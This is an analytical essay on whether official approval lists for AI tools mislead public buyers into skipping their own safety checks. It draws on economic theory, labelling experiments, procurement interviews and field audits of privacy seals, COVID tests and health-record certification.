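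Buyers may well see the keepers of a government list as that best-informed person. If the keepers never looked at safety, the buyers are deferring to people who know less about it than they do, and each later purchase looks like further support. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of thirty years of this work, adds that people are more inclined to follow others when finding things out for themselves costs money, as a council trial does.

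Herds of this kind break easily, though, because they rest on little information. In the 1992 model, one public announcement per thousand people, no more accurate than a single person's own information, raises the chance of settling on the right choice from 81% to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. A published test result or incident report could therefore help a lot. But a vague announcement before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because it discourages the first few from using what they know. Banerjee found that keeping the early choosers from seeing each other's decisions can help everyone who comes later. That would be a reason for several councils to run trials independently before any of them reports what it bought.

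The diners see only which restaurants others chose, but councils can tell each other what their trials found. If they do, most of the problem disappears. A list of customers on a vendor's website doesn't have this effect, because it shows only who chose the product.

### Ratings that became permissions

Buyers may also use a label simply because the rules require it. *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (Partnoy, 1999) made this argument about credit ratings, which private agencies give to bonds according to how likely the borrower is to repay. When regulators write ratings into their rules, a good rating lets an investor do something that would otherwise be forbidden or expensive, which Partnoy called a "regulatory license". The agencies can then sell permission as well as information, and investors have less reason to notice if the information gets worse.

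Partnoy's main historical example closely resembles an approval list. In February 1936 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised America's national banks, barred those banks from buying speculative bonds and referred them to the rating manuals to identify which bonds were speculative. More than 1,000 of about 2,000 publicly traded bond issues failed the test. Bankers protested, and one of their objections was that the rule would give banks a false sense of security about any bond with a good rating. In May the Comptroller told a bankers' convention that each bank's directors were still responsible for its investments, and that his office did not intend to delegate that responsibility to the rating services.

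NHS England takes a similar position in its guidance to buyers of AI scribes. In the Comptroller's case, the disclaimer didn't reduce demand for ratings. Bond issuers began to seek them before selling their bonds, and within a few years the rating agencies agreed that more people were using ratings than ever.

White (2009) told the US Senate's banking committee that regulators had given credit ratings "the force of law", and that by the end of 2000 they recognised only three rating agencies. Those agencies were far too optimistic about securities built from risky mortgages, with serious consequences. White recommended that regulators stop relying on ratings altogether.

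None of this proves that ratings were useless. Partnoy cites a study in which 10% of bonds with Moody's top grade defaulted between 1900 and 1943, against more than 40% of those with a much lower grade. He objects that agencies often downgraded a borrower only after the bad news was out, so the match between grades and defaults exaggerates how well the grades predicted defaults. For much of that period, the rules of the 1930s also did not yet exist, and the agencies had to rely on their reputations to sell ratings.

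A government approval list is a permission from the start. If the officer can buy quickly from the list but must run a full tender for anything else, she would use the list even if she thought a listing was no evidence of safety. One permission can also depend on another, as when FedRAMP made a place on the Schedule one of its conditions for fast-tracking a chatbot.

### Avoiding blame

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore pass unpopular decisions to others, look for scapegoats and back whatever is popular. Weaver observed that these strategies differ from those they would choose if they mainly wanted good policy.

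The argument was about politicians, but it also applies to people who buy software for a council. An officer who picks an unlisted tool has to answer for that choice if the tool fails, whereas with a listed tool she can point to the list. Running her own trial might even make her position worse, since she would be responsible if it missed the fault. The keepers of the list can meanwhile point to their disclaimer, which makes local buyers responsible for safety, so each side's excuse depends on the other having done the check.

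Whether the excuse works is less certain. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) reports survey experiments in which elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it. But a procurement officer answers to managers and auditors rather than voters, and she will act on what she expects them to accept.

### The case for relying on a list

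A list can be useful evidence of safety even if the body that runs it never tests for safety. Spence's condition is that good vendors find it easier to qualify, which is plausible for some requirements. A company that already tests its AI scribe carefully can write the NHS's document on accuracy and bias in an afternoon. One that has never measured its errors has to start measuring them, invent results or abandon its application. If 70% of tools are safe, and this difference means that 60% of safe tools and 40% of unsafe ones get listed, a listed tool is 78% likely to be safe.

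Labels can also improve the products. Albano and Lizzeri's *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (2001) found that a certifier that informs buyers better gives sellers more reason to supply good products, although quality stays lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), which studies how people choose between good and bad AI systems that are hard to tell apart, suggests that even a simple badge can reduce harmful adoption if low-accuracy labels reliably identify the bad systems.

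Relying on a certifier also saves work. Partnoy, though critical of ratings, agrees that people buying meat do better to pay one certifier than to inspect every cut themselves. His example of a certifier whose label deserved its reputation is Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers set up in 1901 to test appliances for hazards. Consumers were relying on its label by the early 1920s, even though no regulation backed it.

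A list could save buyers a great deal of testing. If the keepers really did admit 90% of safe tools and 30% of unsafe ones, all the buyers could skip their trials and 12.5 unsafe tools in 100 would get through, compared with 12 if there were no list and every buyer ran a trial. One good central test would have replaced 100 local ones with almost no loss of safety. FedRAMP's reuse of security reviews depends on the same logic.

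The table applies the officer's 60% trial to each version of the list. The figures are for every 100 listed tools that buyers consider.

| Who gets onto the list | Chance that a listed tool is safe | Unsafe tools | Slip through if all buyers test | Slip through if half test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of safe tools, 30% of unsafe | 87.5% | 12.5 | 5 | 8.8 |
| 60% of safe tools, 40% of unsafe | 77.8% | 22.2 | 8.9 | 15.6 |
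| Equal shares of both | 70% | 30 | 12 | 21 |
| 40% of safe tools, 50% of unsafe | 65.1% | 34.9 | 14 | 24.4 |

The second row complicates both sides' arguments. That list is real evidence of safety, and it makes buyers safer if they go on testing as before. But if half of them stop testing, they let in 15.6 unsafe tools, more than the 12 they would have let in with no list. The list does more good than harm only if fewer than about 23% of buyers stop testing because of it.

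### What would settle the disagreement

Most of the dispute is about whether safe products get onto the list more easily than unsafe ones. If listed products fail less often than unlisted ones, vendors' paperwork may be a better guide to safety than it appears. If they fail more often, the most likely explanation is adverse selection, unless listed products are used for harder tasks.

What a listing shows about safety is separate from what readers believe. A buyer who correctly puts the chance that a listed system is safe at 70% has not been misled, however little the list's keepers checked. The harm should be greatest where the keepers checked little and the listing raises people's estimates a lot.

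Which checks buyers drop also matters, because a central body can replace a council's review of encryption but not its trial with local accents and noisy rooms. The arithmetic above depends on a council's trial working equally well on listed and unlisted tools. If the list's keepers have already removed tools with obvious faults, the faults in the remaining tools will be harder for a council to catch.

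How long buyers can stay wrong about a listing depends on feedback. If failures are visible and somebody records which product caused them, buyers should learn how well a listing predicts safety, much as employers do with credentials in Spence's model. A wrong belief can last for years if failures go unnoticed or if nobody buys from outside the list.

Finally, permissions and fear of blame may lead buyers to neglect checks whatever they believe about a product. Signalling and herding work by changing those beliefs, so where they are the cause, a clearer label or a published test result ought to change how buyers behave. But if buyers can correctly describe what the list's keepers checked and still skip their own trials, better disclaimers won't help. The remedy would have to change what the rules require of buyers or whom their managers hold responsible.

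## Experiments, surveys and interviews: how people read an official listing

The clearest experiments on how people read an official label are about medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines a drug's benefits and harms before approving it, so people are mostly right to infer that an approved drug works, but many infer much more than that.

### Approved and "breakthrough" medicines

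Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin ran a randomised online trial with 2,944 American adults (Medical Xpress, *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits*, 2011). In it, 39% of respondents believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs (Henry, *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions*, 2011). In fact, the FDA can approve a drug with a modest benefit.

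The participants also chose between imaginary drugs. One pair had the same benefits and harms, but the FDA had approved one drug that year and the other eight years earlier. The older drug was the safer choice, because rare side effects may come to light only after many people have taken a medicine. Slides published by the National Academies show that 66% of people given no explanation chose the new drug, compared with 47% of those who read two sentences about rare side effects. Random choice would give about 50%, so the explanation seems to have removed the preference for the new drug without creating much of a preference for the older one.

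The choices were hypothetical, and a patient whose doctor had recommended one of the drugs might have chosen differently. But the 39% who misunderstood approval were reporting what they believed, which doesn't depend on how realistic the choice was.

The FDA's "breakthrough therapy" designation is a closer parallel to an approval list. The agency uses it to speed up the development of promising drugs for serious illnesses, much as FedRAMP moves some chatbots to the front of its queue. A drug can receive the designation long before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer.

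In *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015), Tamar Krishnamurti and colleagues tested how the public understands the word "breakthrough". They gave each participant one of five descriptions of a lung cancer drug. The Rheumatologist reports that the basic version contained only facts: the drug shrank tumours in about half of the patients, the effect lasted seven months, and side effects included diarrhoea, nausea and vomiting. A second version added "promising", and a third added "breakthrough". The last two used "breakthrough" with a caveat, such as a warning that continued approval might depend on further trials.

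About 25% of people who read a description calling a drug "breakthrough" or "promising" thought it was very effective, compared with 11% of those who read only the facts, according to Fierce Pharma's *JAMA: 'Breakthrough' talk in FDA press releases could unfairly sway consumers*. Up to 60% called the evidence strong, compared with 43%. The trial's registration, *FDA "Breakthrough Drugs"*, lists 458 participants, or about 90 for each version if the groups were equal. With groups that small, the true difference in the share who thought the drug was very effective could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 25 percentage points.

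The word "promising", which is not an official category, raised people's opinion of the drug about as much as "breakthrough" did. Some apparent deference to official labels may therefore be a response to any favourable word. The bodies that run approval lists also write press releases, and buyers may remember phrases such as GSA's "trusted path" or the NHS's "backed by" better than the conditions for getting on the list.

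Many doctors also misunderstood the designation. Kesselheim and colleagues surveyed American internists and specialists in endocrinology, haematology and infectious diseases, drawn at random from a national register. Of the 1,148 doctors they contacted, 692 replied (Deak, 2016), and 52% wrongly believed that a drug needs strong evidence from randomised trials to earn the designation (Medical Xpress, 2016). Four in ten did not reply, so the true figure for the profession could be higher or lower.

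These doctors knew far more about medicine than a typical procurement officer knows about speech recognition, but their training didn't tell them what the FDA had required for this particular label. A council officer may find it easier to check a list's entry conditions before using it, since a doctor deals with dozens of drugs and several kinds of designation, but the officer would still have to think to check.

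### Explanations and disclaimers

Schwartz and Woloshin's very short explanation worked. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* quotes their conclusion that explanations without a recommendation worked as well as those with one.

Krishnamurti's caveats also made people less likely to believe, wrongly, that the drug was proven to save lives. Of those who read the plain "breakthrough" version, 31% believed this, compared with 10% to 16% of those who read a version with a caveat, according to Consultant360's *FDA's 'breakthrough drug' terminology confuses the public*.

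The caveats had much less effect on people's choices. At the end of the survey, all participants read two descriptions of a drug for a life-threatening condition, and more than 90% chose the one that included the word "breakthrough". If the five groups were equal in size, two-fifths of the participants had just read a caveat about the word. Even if everyone who rejected the "breakthrough" drug was in those two groups, at least three-quarters of the people in them must have chosen it. The choice exaggerates the strength of the preference, because even someone who thought the word meant very little had a reason to pick the "breakthrough" drug.

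Disclaimers on AI have had weaker effects. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people and a sycophantic AI system, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. Participants saw no label, a notice that they were dealing with an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the effects of sycophancy.

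The plain notice made no detectable difference. The two stronger warnings reduced trust in the system's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and trust in its morals by 0.16 to 0.18. The largest of these effects means that a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would trust the system's morals less than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. The warnings had only a limited effect on how much the system's advice influenced people.

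*The Transparency Trap* (2026) collected 378 ratings of advice paragraphs that carried various AI disclaimers. Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5, and participants generally found the advice credible whichever disclaimer they saw. This evidence is weaker because the same people rated several paragraphs, and because high trust in advice is not a mistake if the advice is good.

The medical explanations may have done better because each gave the reader a fact that contradicted a specific mistaken belief. The AI warnings described a general weakness, and the experiments measured overall trust, which is probably harder to change. If that is the reason, NHS England's disclaimer about its registry is the less effective kind. It states who is responsible for a hospital's choice, but a reader could accept it and still believe that the NHS had measured each scribe's errors.

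### Certification labels on AI

Scharowski et al. (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in Switzerland for *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, an early study of labels for AI products. A label made respondents more willing to trust and use an AI system, especially when the stakes were high. The interviewees thought a label could ease their worries about privacy but were less sure that it could settle whether the system worked well, so at least some people distinguished data protection from performance when asked to think about it.

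Later results have been mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which AI certification labels had no effect on trust, and research in which security seals on shopping websites increased it. It also describes a possible explanation, a "trust tipping point", where a label helps a product that people have doubts about but adds nothing to one they already trust. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Almeida, Glaum and Scott, 2026) reported three studies in which a simple "Trustworthy AI" label increased people's trust in an AI system and their intention to use it.

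People ought to trust a system more when an honest auditor has labelled it trustworthy, so an increase in trust doesn't by itself show that they misread the label. To detect a misreading, an experiment has to vary what the label covers or who issued it, and see whether people's trust changes accordingly.

*Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) found that labels covering only data security and privacy can affect people's trust in an AI product as a whole, and that products without any label got an intermediate level of trust. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the worry about approval lists, which often check data protection and little else. However, it is reasonable to trust a product more because it keeps data safe, and a mistake only to conclude that it also transcribes accurately. A general question about trust can't distinguish between these two responses.

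People also care who issues a label. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) had mixed feelings about companies certifying themselves, and one wanted a centralised scheme "such that not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". People could easily mistake a government registry of self-certified products for such a scheme.

*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to vary who approved the AI. In it, 3,000 American adults imagined visiting a clinic with a rash that an AI system would diagnose from a photograph. Each person compared six pairs of visits. The visits varied at random in the AI's accuracy, its training data, whether a clinician was present, and whether the FDA, the Mayo Clinic (a famous American hospital) or the local hospital had approved the AI.

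The table gives the average change in the chance that people chose a visit, in percentage points.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI about the same as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI about the same as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
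| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | +11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No local certification | +7.8 |

Bracic and colleagues emphasise that performance mattered most, which is reassuring because it means an official label doesn't override everything else when people know how accurate a system is. But the size of the performance effect depends on including an AI that is worse than a general practitioner, which few people would want. Moving from general practitioner to specialist level added only 5.7 points, about half as much as FDA approval. On these averages, people would prefer an approved AI that matches a general practitioner to an unapproved one that matches a specialist. The averages may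 not hold for that exact pair, since the study wasn't designed to measure particular combinations. The preference may also have been reasonable, if people doubted the accuracy claim and took approval as a sign that someone had checked it.

Local certification had the smallest effect of the three, which suggests that the West Yorkshire council's residents would find a national listing more convincing than the council's own trial. Yet Bracic and colleagues note that a local review can show whether a system works in the place that will use it, which a national body cannot easily do.

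Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect of approval in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*. They asked 340 American patients to compare pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. A line about regulatory approval made people 19.3 percentage points more likely to trust a device, and high rather than low accuracy made them 16.6 points more likely to. The margins of error overlap, so the two effects were about equal. Approval also made people 13.3 points more likely to choose a device for use, compared with 14.9 points for high accuracy.

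Whether the label described the manufacturer's safety audits as proactive or merely reactive changed patients' trust by 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Testing the device on outside data instead of the developer's own raised trust by 2.8 points. A safety engineer would probably care about both more than the patients did.

In a second experiment, the patients rated labels one at a time. A line about regulatory approval doubled the odds that a patient would agree more strongly that the label "gives me all the information I need about the AI device". Neither high accuracy nor an endorsement from medical experts affected this answer. Information about oversight by a doctor and about the device's advantages had smaller effects than approval.

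This is the most direct evidence from these experiments of how over-reliance might begin, because people who feel they have all the information they need have little reason to look for more. But Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether the patients stopped looking, and the approval line did not make patients noticeably more likely to say the label helped them decide whether to use the device.

In the paired comparisons, approval raised trust by 25.1 points among patients with high health literacy and by 13.6 among those with low health literacy, so poor understanding does not explain the effect. The more literate patients may simply have read the labels more carefully, since they also responded more to accuracy. Because more than three-quarters of participants had a university degree and all were volunteers from a research register, the average effect in the general population could be smaller.

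Both experiments concern approval for safety or effectiveness, and participants imagined their own medical care. A patient who trusts a device because a safety regulator has approved it interprets the label roughly as the regulator intends. A place on a purchasing list might impress people less, or they might not distinguish it from a regulator's approval.

### What public buyers check

Interviews with professional buyers give a different picture from the experiments. The buyers often know that they lack assurance, and buy anyway.

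Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities, most of them in technology departments, between December 2023 and June 2024. The researchers found them through personal introductions. The sample leans towards large cities, and small towns with fewer specialists may well check less.

A full purchase in these cities involved a public call for proposals, committee scoring, a demonstration and a negotiated contract. Most AI never went through this process. Employees bought cheap tools on a purchasing card, used free ones, accepted donated ones or "piggybacked" on a contract that another government had already negotiated.

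Piggybacking is the closest of these routes to buying from an approval list, because the second city relies on work the first one has done. Cities that piggybacked often skipped the negotiation in which they could have added their own terms. Some of the cities had written new clauses for AI, such as a duty to fix incidents and a right to monitor accuracy, but these generally didn't cover tools bought by piggybacking. If the first government hadn't asked for such terms, the second usually went without them too.

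The price limits had a similar effect. One procurement director explained that her city used them to "triage risk", reasoning that the riskiest projects cost the most. Price is a reasonable guide to risk for roadworks but a poor one for AI, where a free tool can do as much damage as an expensive one. An IT leader in another city recalled an employee who used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent, which could have exposed residents' information.

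In many of the cities, the only check that still applied was a review by the IT department, and in some even that was optional. These reviews covered security, ease of use and set-up, and compatibility with the city's other software. Reviewers didn't usually check whether the system worked, or whether it would work on data unlike its developers' own. Reviewers of ordinary software often assume that a program does what its makers intended. One participant said that when their team bought a chatbot service, inaccurate answers were "not part of the conversation" with the vendor.

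So the local check overlapped with what a central list already covers. A city that bought a FedRAMP-authorised chatbot and then ran its own IT review might have checked the chatbot's security twice without ever checking its accuracy.

Three of the seven cities did better, with a separate review for AI that could also cover free tools. Rebecca (a pseudonym), an IT leader in a city whose policy required such reviews, refused to buy a system after the vendor called basic information about the system's performance "proprietary". In other cities the reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor did not meet the city's standards.

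Asking for accuracy figures didn't always help. Jennifer, a privacy manager, said that her department asked vendors for a statistical measure of performance but couldn't tell whether the number was good. Vendors tested their products on their own data, which made the products hard to compare. Patients have a similar difficulty. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, some participants thought a stated accuracy was enough reason to trust a system, one set her own minimum at 75%, and others wanted to know what the errors would cause.

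Several of the city employees therefore wanted somebody else to vet AI systems for them, for instance through independent certification. People who badly want an outside body to judge a product's safety have a motive to believe that an official listing means one has done so. Johnson and colleagues did not ask whether anyone had made that mistake. Their examples show rules that let buyers skip checks whatever the buyers believed, and none shows a buyer skipping a check because she thought a listing proved safety.

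In *Spending wisely*, a study of English councils for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Machirori and Studman (2024) asked more directly about approved suppliers. They interviewed 29 experts from 19 organisations and held a workshop for 17 people. Participants included council staff, AI suppliers, regulators and academics. Many English councils buy through frameworks, which are central agreements that list approved suppliers. Both buyers and suppliers said that these frameworks "offer no obvious assurances" about whether or how anyone had vetted the suppliers or their technology.

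These participants said they couldn't tell what approval meant, which counts against the simplest version of the second claim, that readers infer safety from a listing. But the paper doesn't report how many people said so, and experts who agree to discuss the problems of AI procurement are likely to be more sceptical than a procurement officer who has two weeks to choose a tool.

Their scepticism didn't lead to thorough checking either. Machirori and Studman found that councils lacked the time and skills to question vendors' claims, so councils relied on vendors to provide expertise and to monitor how well the vendors' own products worked. The company listed on a framework sometimes hadn't developed the AI, which put another firm between the council and anyone who could answer a technical question. Some vendors also exaggerated how widely other councils used their products and how well those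 products had worked. Councils shared too little information to catch these exaggerations, the same condition under which the diners in Banerjee's model all choose the wrong restaurant.

If this is typical, such buyers need test results they can interpret, or the time and staff to run a trial, more than they need another disclaimer. Some of the American cities could not run a trial first, because the vendor would give them access to the system only after they had signed a contract. After the system caused problems, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to.

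Manufacturers face the same problem with the parts and ingredients they buy, and they commonly keep lists of approved suppliers. They inspect deliveries from those suppliers less, but they don't stop inspecting them. Under US rules for making medicines, for example, a drug company may accept a supplier's own analysis of an ingredient instead of repeating every test. It must still run at least one test to confirm the ingredient's identity, and must periodically check that the supplier's analyses are reliable. A council could treat listed AI tools similarly, accepting the central review of encryption but always running a few of its own recordings through the tool.

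### An experiment on a procurement list

None of these experiments used an AI procurement list. The trials show how patients and doctors read labels on medicines and medical AI, and the interviews describe what buyers do but do not establish why they do it. An experiment with real procurement staff could separate the effect of being listed from the effect of the easier purchasing that usually comes with it.

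Each buyer would read about the same transcription tool, in one of five versions:

| Version | Is the tool listed? | How can the council buy it? | What else does the buyer read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Full tender | Nothing |
| B | No | Quick purchase | Nothing |
| C | Yes | Quick purchase | Nothing |
| D | Yes | Quick purchase | The list's keepers do not endorse any supplier |
| E | Yes | Quick purchase | The keepers checked finances, price and encryption, and nobody has tested the tool's accuracy |

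The buyers would then have 20 hours to divide between calling other customers, reading security documents, testing the tool on recordings and doing other work. Those who tested it would see sample transcripts, some with errors like the ones Harrington and colleagues found. Everyone would also estimate the chance that the tool was safe and say what they thought the list's keepers had checked. Buyers would earn a bonus for spare hours and a larger one for avoiding an unsafe tool, which would make their choices less hypothetical than those in the drug trials.

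Comparing B with C would isolate the effect of the listing. If buyers in C thought the tool was safer and tested it less, that would be good evidence of over-reliance. If they only spent less time on security documents, it would not be good evidence, because someone else had checked the encryption. If they tested less without thinking the tool was safer, a more likely explanation would be that the listing protected them from blame. Comparing A with B would show how much a quick purchase reduces testing by itself, and comparing D with E would show how the effect of a general disclaimer differs from that of a specific fact.

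Suppose that 60% of buyers would test an unlisted tool and 45% would test a listed one. The experiment would need about 170 buyers for each version, or about 870 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. That many procurement officers would be hard to recruit. Comparing only versions B and C would take about 350 and would answer the most important question. Members of the public would be much easier to recruit, but they have no experience of justifying a failed purchase to an auditor.

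## Field measurements: how listed products and suppliers performed

Researchers and auditors have checked products and suppliers after approval in several fields, including privacy seals on websites, rapid COVID-19 tests, hospital software and home insulation. Their measurements show fairly directly how well each scheme screened its applicants. The measurements are weaker evidence that a listing misled buyers, because most of the studies recorded neither what buyers believed nor which checks they dropped.

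### Privacy seals on websites

TRUSTe sold website owners a privacy seal for up to $7,999 a year. To earn it, a site had to disclose how it collected and used personal information, and accept complaints through TRUSTe's "Watchdog" process. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants wrote about themselves, and the seal's rules didn't restrict the software a site offered for download.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether sites with a TRUSTe seal were safer than other sites. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose robots entered a different email address in each web form and counted the messages each address received. The robots also installed every program they found on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Among about half a million popular sites, 924 had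 a TRUSTe seal. By SiteAdvisor's data, 50 of those (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites.

Some of this difference could come from the kind of site that buys a seal. A robot can find more problems on a shop's site with sign-up forms and downloads than on a page of text. Edelman controlled for each site's traffic and for whether its address ended in .com or .org, then repeated the analysis using only sites with forms or downloads. The difference was smaller than the headline figures suggest, but still statistically significant. For a busy site with forms or downloads, his coefficients imply roughly a 7% chance of being untrustworthy with the seal and 5% without it.

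TRUSTe's membership also seems to have got worse over time. SiteAdvisor later rated none of the 28 members from January 1998 untrustworthy, but it gave that rating to 3.4% of the 1,554 members from January 2006, a count that isn't limited to popular sites. Edelman had no ratings from the early years, so he assumed that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. If he was right, the trend fits adverse selection, in which respectable early members gave the seal a reputation that worse applicants could later benefit from.

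BBBOnLine, a stricter seal run by the Better Business Bureau, did better. Applicants had to belong to the Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen privacy rules. Only 3 of its 287 sites (1%) were untrustworthy. A group of 287 ordinary sites would contain about seven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and could be luck. The stricter checks were also slow, and BBBOnLine built up a backlog of applicants. It had issued only 631 certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants.

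TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusions when he first published them. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. It also argued that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. Edelman had named four certified sites as especially bad. TRUSTe replied that two had left the programme, a third had been listed as a member because of a database error, and the fourth would have to submit its software to a new certification programme.

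In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman replied that Maxmoolah, one of the two sites that had left, had held the seal for more than 13 months. An email address given to Maxmoolah had received 485 messages a week. The site that TRUSTe said it had listed by mistake was one of several near-identical sites on the member list, at least some of which had been there for 17 months or longer.

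TRUSTe was right that SiteAdvisor had measured something different. A site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's privacy rules, so the comparison can't show whether TRUSTe enforced them. It does show that visitors couldn't infer from the seal that a site was safe to use, which is the inference that matters for approval lists.

Edelman had much less evidence that visitors made that inference. One seal holder credited TRUSTe with an increase in registrations, but TRUSTe was using that testimonial to sell seals. Edelman also pointed out that companies could test a seal's effect on sales by showing it to only some visitors, and that hundreds of companies kept renewing. In its terms and conditions, TRUSTe told users not to rely on its certifications, much as NHS England disclaims any endorsement of the suppliers on its registry of AI scribes.

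Like that registry, TRUSTe relied on applicants' accounts of themselves, but the incentives to apply were different. A privacy seal did little for a website except make it look trustworthy, and a famous company could do without it. A place on an AI approval list makes it easier to sell to the government, which the best vendors also want to do. Adverse selection should therefore be weaker for AI lists, so Edelman's figures show the risk of relying on self-declaration but can't be used to estimate how many listed AI tools are unsafe.

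### Rapid COVID-19 tests in Germany

Germany kept a list of rapid antigen tests for which officials could compare manufacturers' claims with laboratory results. In 2020, European manufacturers of these tests for professional use could apply the CE mark, which declares that a product meets EU requirements, without any outside check. Before the German health ministry would pay for a test, the manufacturer also had to document a study of at least 100 people in which the test detected more than 80% of infected people in the first week of symptoms and gave negative results for more than 97% of uninfected people. A federal agency then listed the test as eligible for reimbursement.

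The manufacturer could run the study itself or commission it, so government scientists independently evaluated products from the list. In *Comparative sensitivity evaluation for 122 CE-marked rapid diagnostic tests*, Scheiblauer, Filomena and colleagues (2021) tried every product on the same 50 samples, pooled from the swabs of infected people. To pass, a test had to detect at least 75% of the 17 or 18 samples with the most virus. These samples are the easiest to detect and come from the people most likely to infect others.

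Of the 122 tests, 96 passed and 26 (21%) failed. Few of the failures were close. The best of the failing tests detected two-thirds of the high-virus samples, and twelve detected a third or fewer. Two others failed because they showed a faint positive line for every sample, including those with no virus, as *Author's correction for Euro Surveill. 2021;26(44)* (2022) later clarified. Nearly all the manufacturers had advertised a sensitivity above 90%. Scheiblauer and colleagues suggested that some had chosen samples with a lot of virus for their own studies, or used very few samples.

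The evaluation was lenient in one respect, because a line that two technicians read differently counted as a positive. It was also narrow, because the scientists tested pooled samples in a laboratory instead of patients in a clinic and couldn't check whether a product's batches worked equally well. They avoided testing the same product twice under different brand names, so 21% is a share of distinct products, not of the tests people used.

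After the evaluation, officials removed the failing tests from the payment list and published the names of those that had passed. Being listed then meant much more, because all 122 products had originally been listed on the basis of manufacturers' paperwork, and a fairly simple laboratory comparison had identified the bad ones. The government could have listed only tests that had already passed, but in a pandemic that would also have delayed the 96 good ones.

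Even the improved list didn't distinguish between tests that performed very differently. On samples with somewhat less virus, two passing tests detected none and four detected 96%. A clinic that treated all the listed tests as equally good could have bought one that missed many infections. Scheiblauer and colleagues didn't ask what clinics believed, though, so their results show that the initial screening was weak, but not whether the list misled anyone.

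A government could test AI scribes in a similar way by giving each one the same 50 recorded consultations and counting the errors in its notes. The Auditor General of Ontario did this with only two simulated consultations. Results from a larger set would help the officer in West Yorkshire much more than a declaration from the vendor, especially if some of the recordings had local accents and background noise. But testing would be harder than it was for antigen tests, because a vendor could change its model after passing or, if it knew the recordings in advance, adjust its software to do well only on those.

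### Health records in American hospitals

American regulators faced that second problem with electronic health records. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* reports that the US government has spent more than $30 billion to get hospitals and clinics to adopt them. Hospitals and doctors had to use certified software to receive the subsidies, so certification worked as an approval list. Certifiers tested whether a product could perform required functions, such as retrieving a drug's standard code.

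In 2017 the software company eClinicalWorks agreed to pay $155 million to settle US Justice Department allegations that it had obtained its certification dishonestly. According to the department, the company knew which 16 drug codes the certifiers would test and typed those codes directly into the software, instead of making it able to look up any drug. The settlement included no finding of liability. If the allegations were true, the software had passed a real test, but its certificate gave the doctors who bought it almost no evidence of how it would handle other drugs.

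Certifiers also accepted weak evidence on usability, even though a confusing screen can lead a doctor to order the wrong dose. In 2015 Ratwani and colleagues reviewed the usability reports of 41 certified vendors. Of these vendors, 34% hadn't stated what design process they used, although certification required it, and 63% had tested their product on fewer than the standard 15 people.

The best measurements of safety come from a simulation that American hospitals run on their own health record systems. A clinician enters orders for made-up patients, many based on real cases in which a drug injured or killed somebody, and records whether the software gives a warning. Some of the orders are harmless, to detect software that warns about everything. Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020) analysed results from 2,314 hospitals between 2009 and 2018 in *National Trends in the Safety Performance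 of Electronic Health Record Systems*.

| Type of dangerous order | Warned about in 2009 | Warned about in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks, such as allergies and clashes between two drugs | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks, such as a drug that is unsafe given the patient's test results or illness | 29.6% | 46.1% |

In 2018, after years of subsidies for certified software, the average hospital's system still missed about a third of the dangerous drug orders in a test. It caught 98% of those that conflicted with a patient's allergies but only 33% of those that were dangerous because of the patient's diagnosis. The hospitals volunteered for the test and were probably more interested in safety than most, so the national figures may be worse.

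Classen and colleagues did not record which systems were certified or compare them with uncertified ones. Their results therefore show only that a certified system could still miss many dangerous orders, not whether certification made hospitals safer. Buying the software was probably still a good idea. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* pooled six studies and found about half as many preventable drug injuries with electronic ordering as with paper. Most of the research it reviewed compared hospitals before and after the switch, so other improvements may explain part of the difference.

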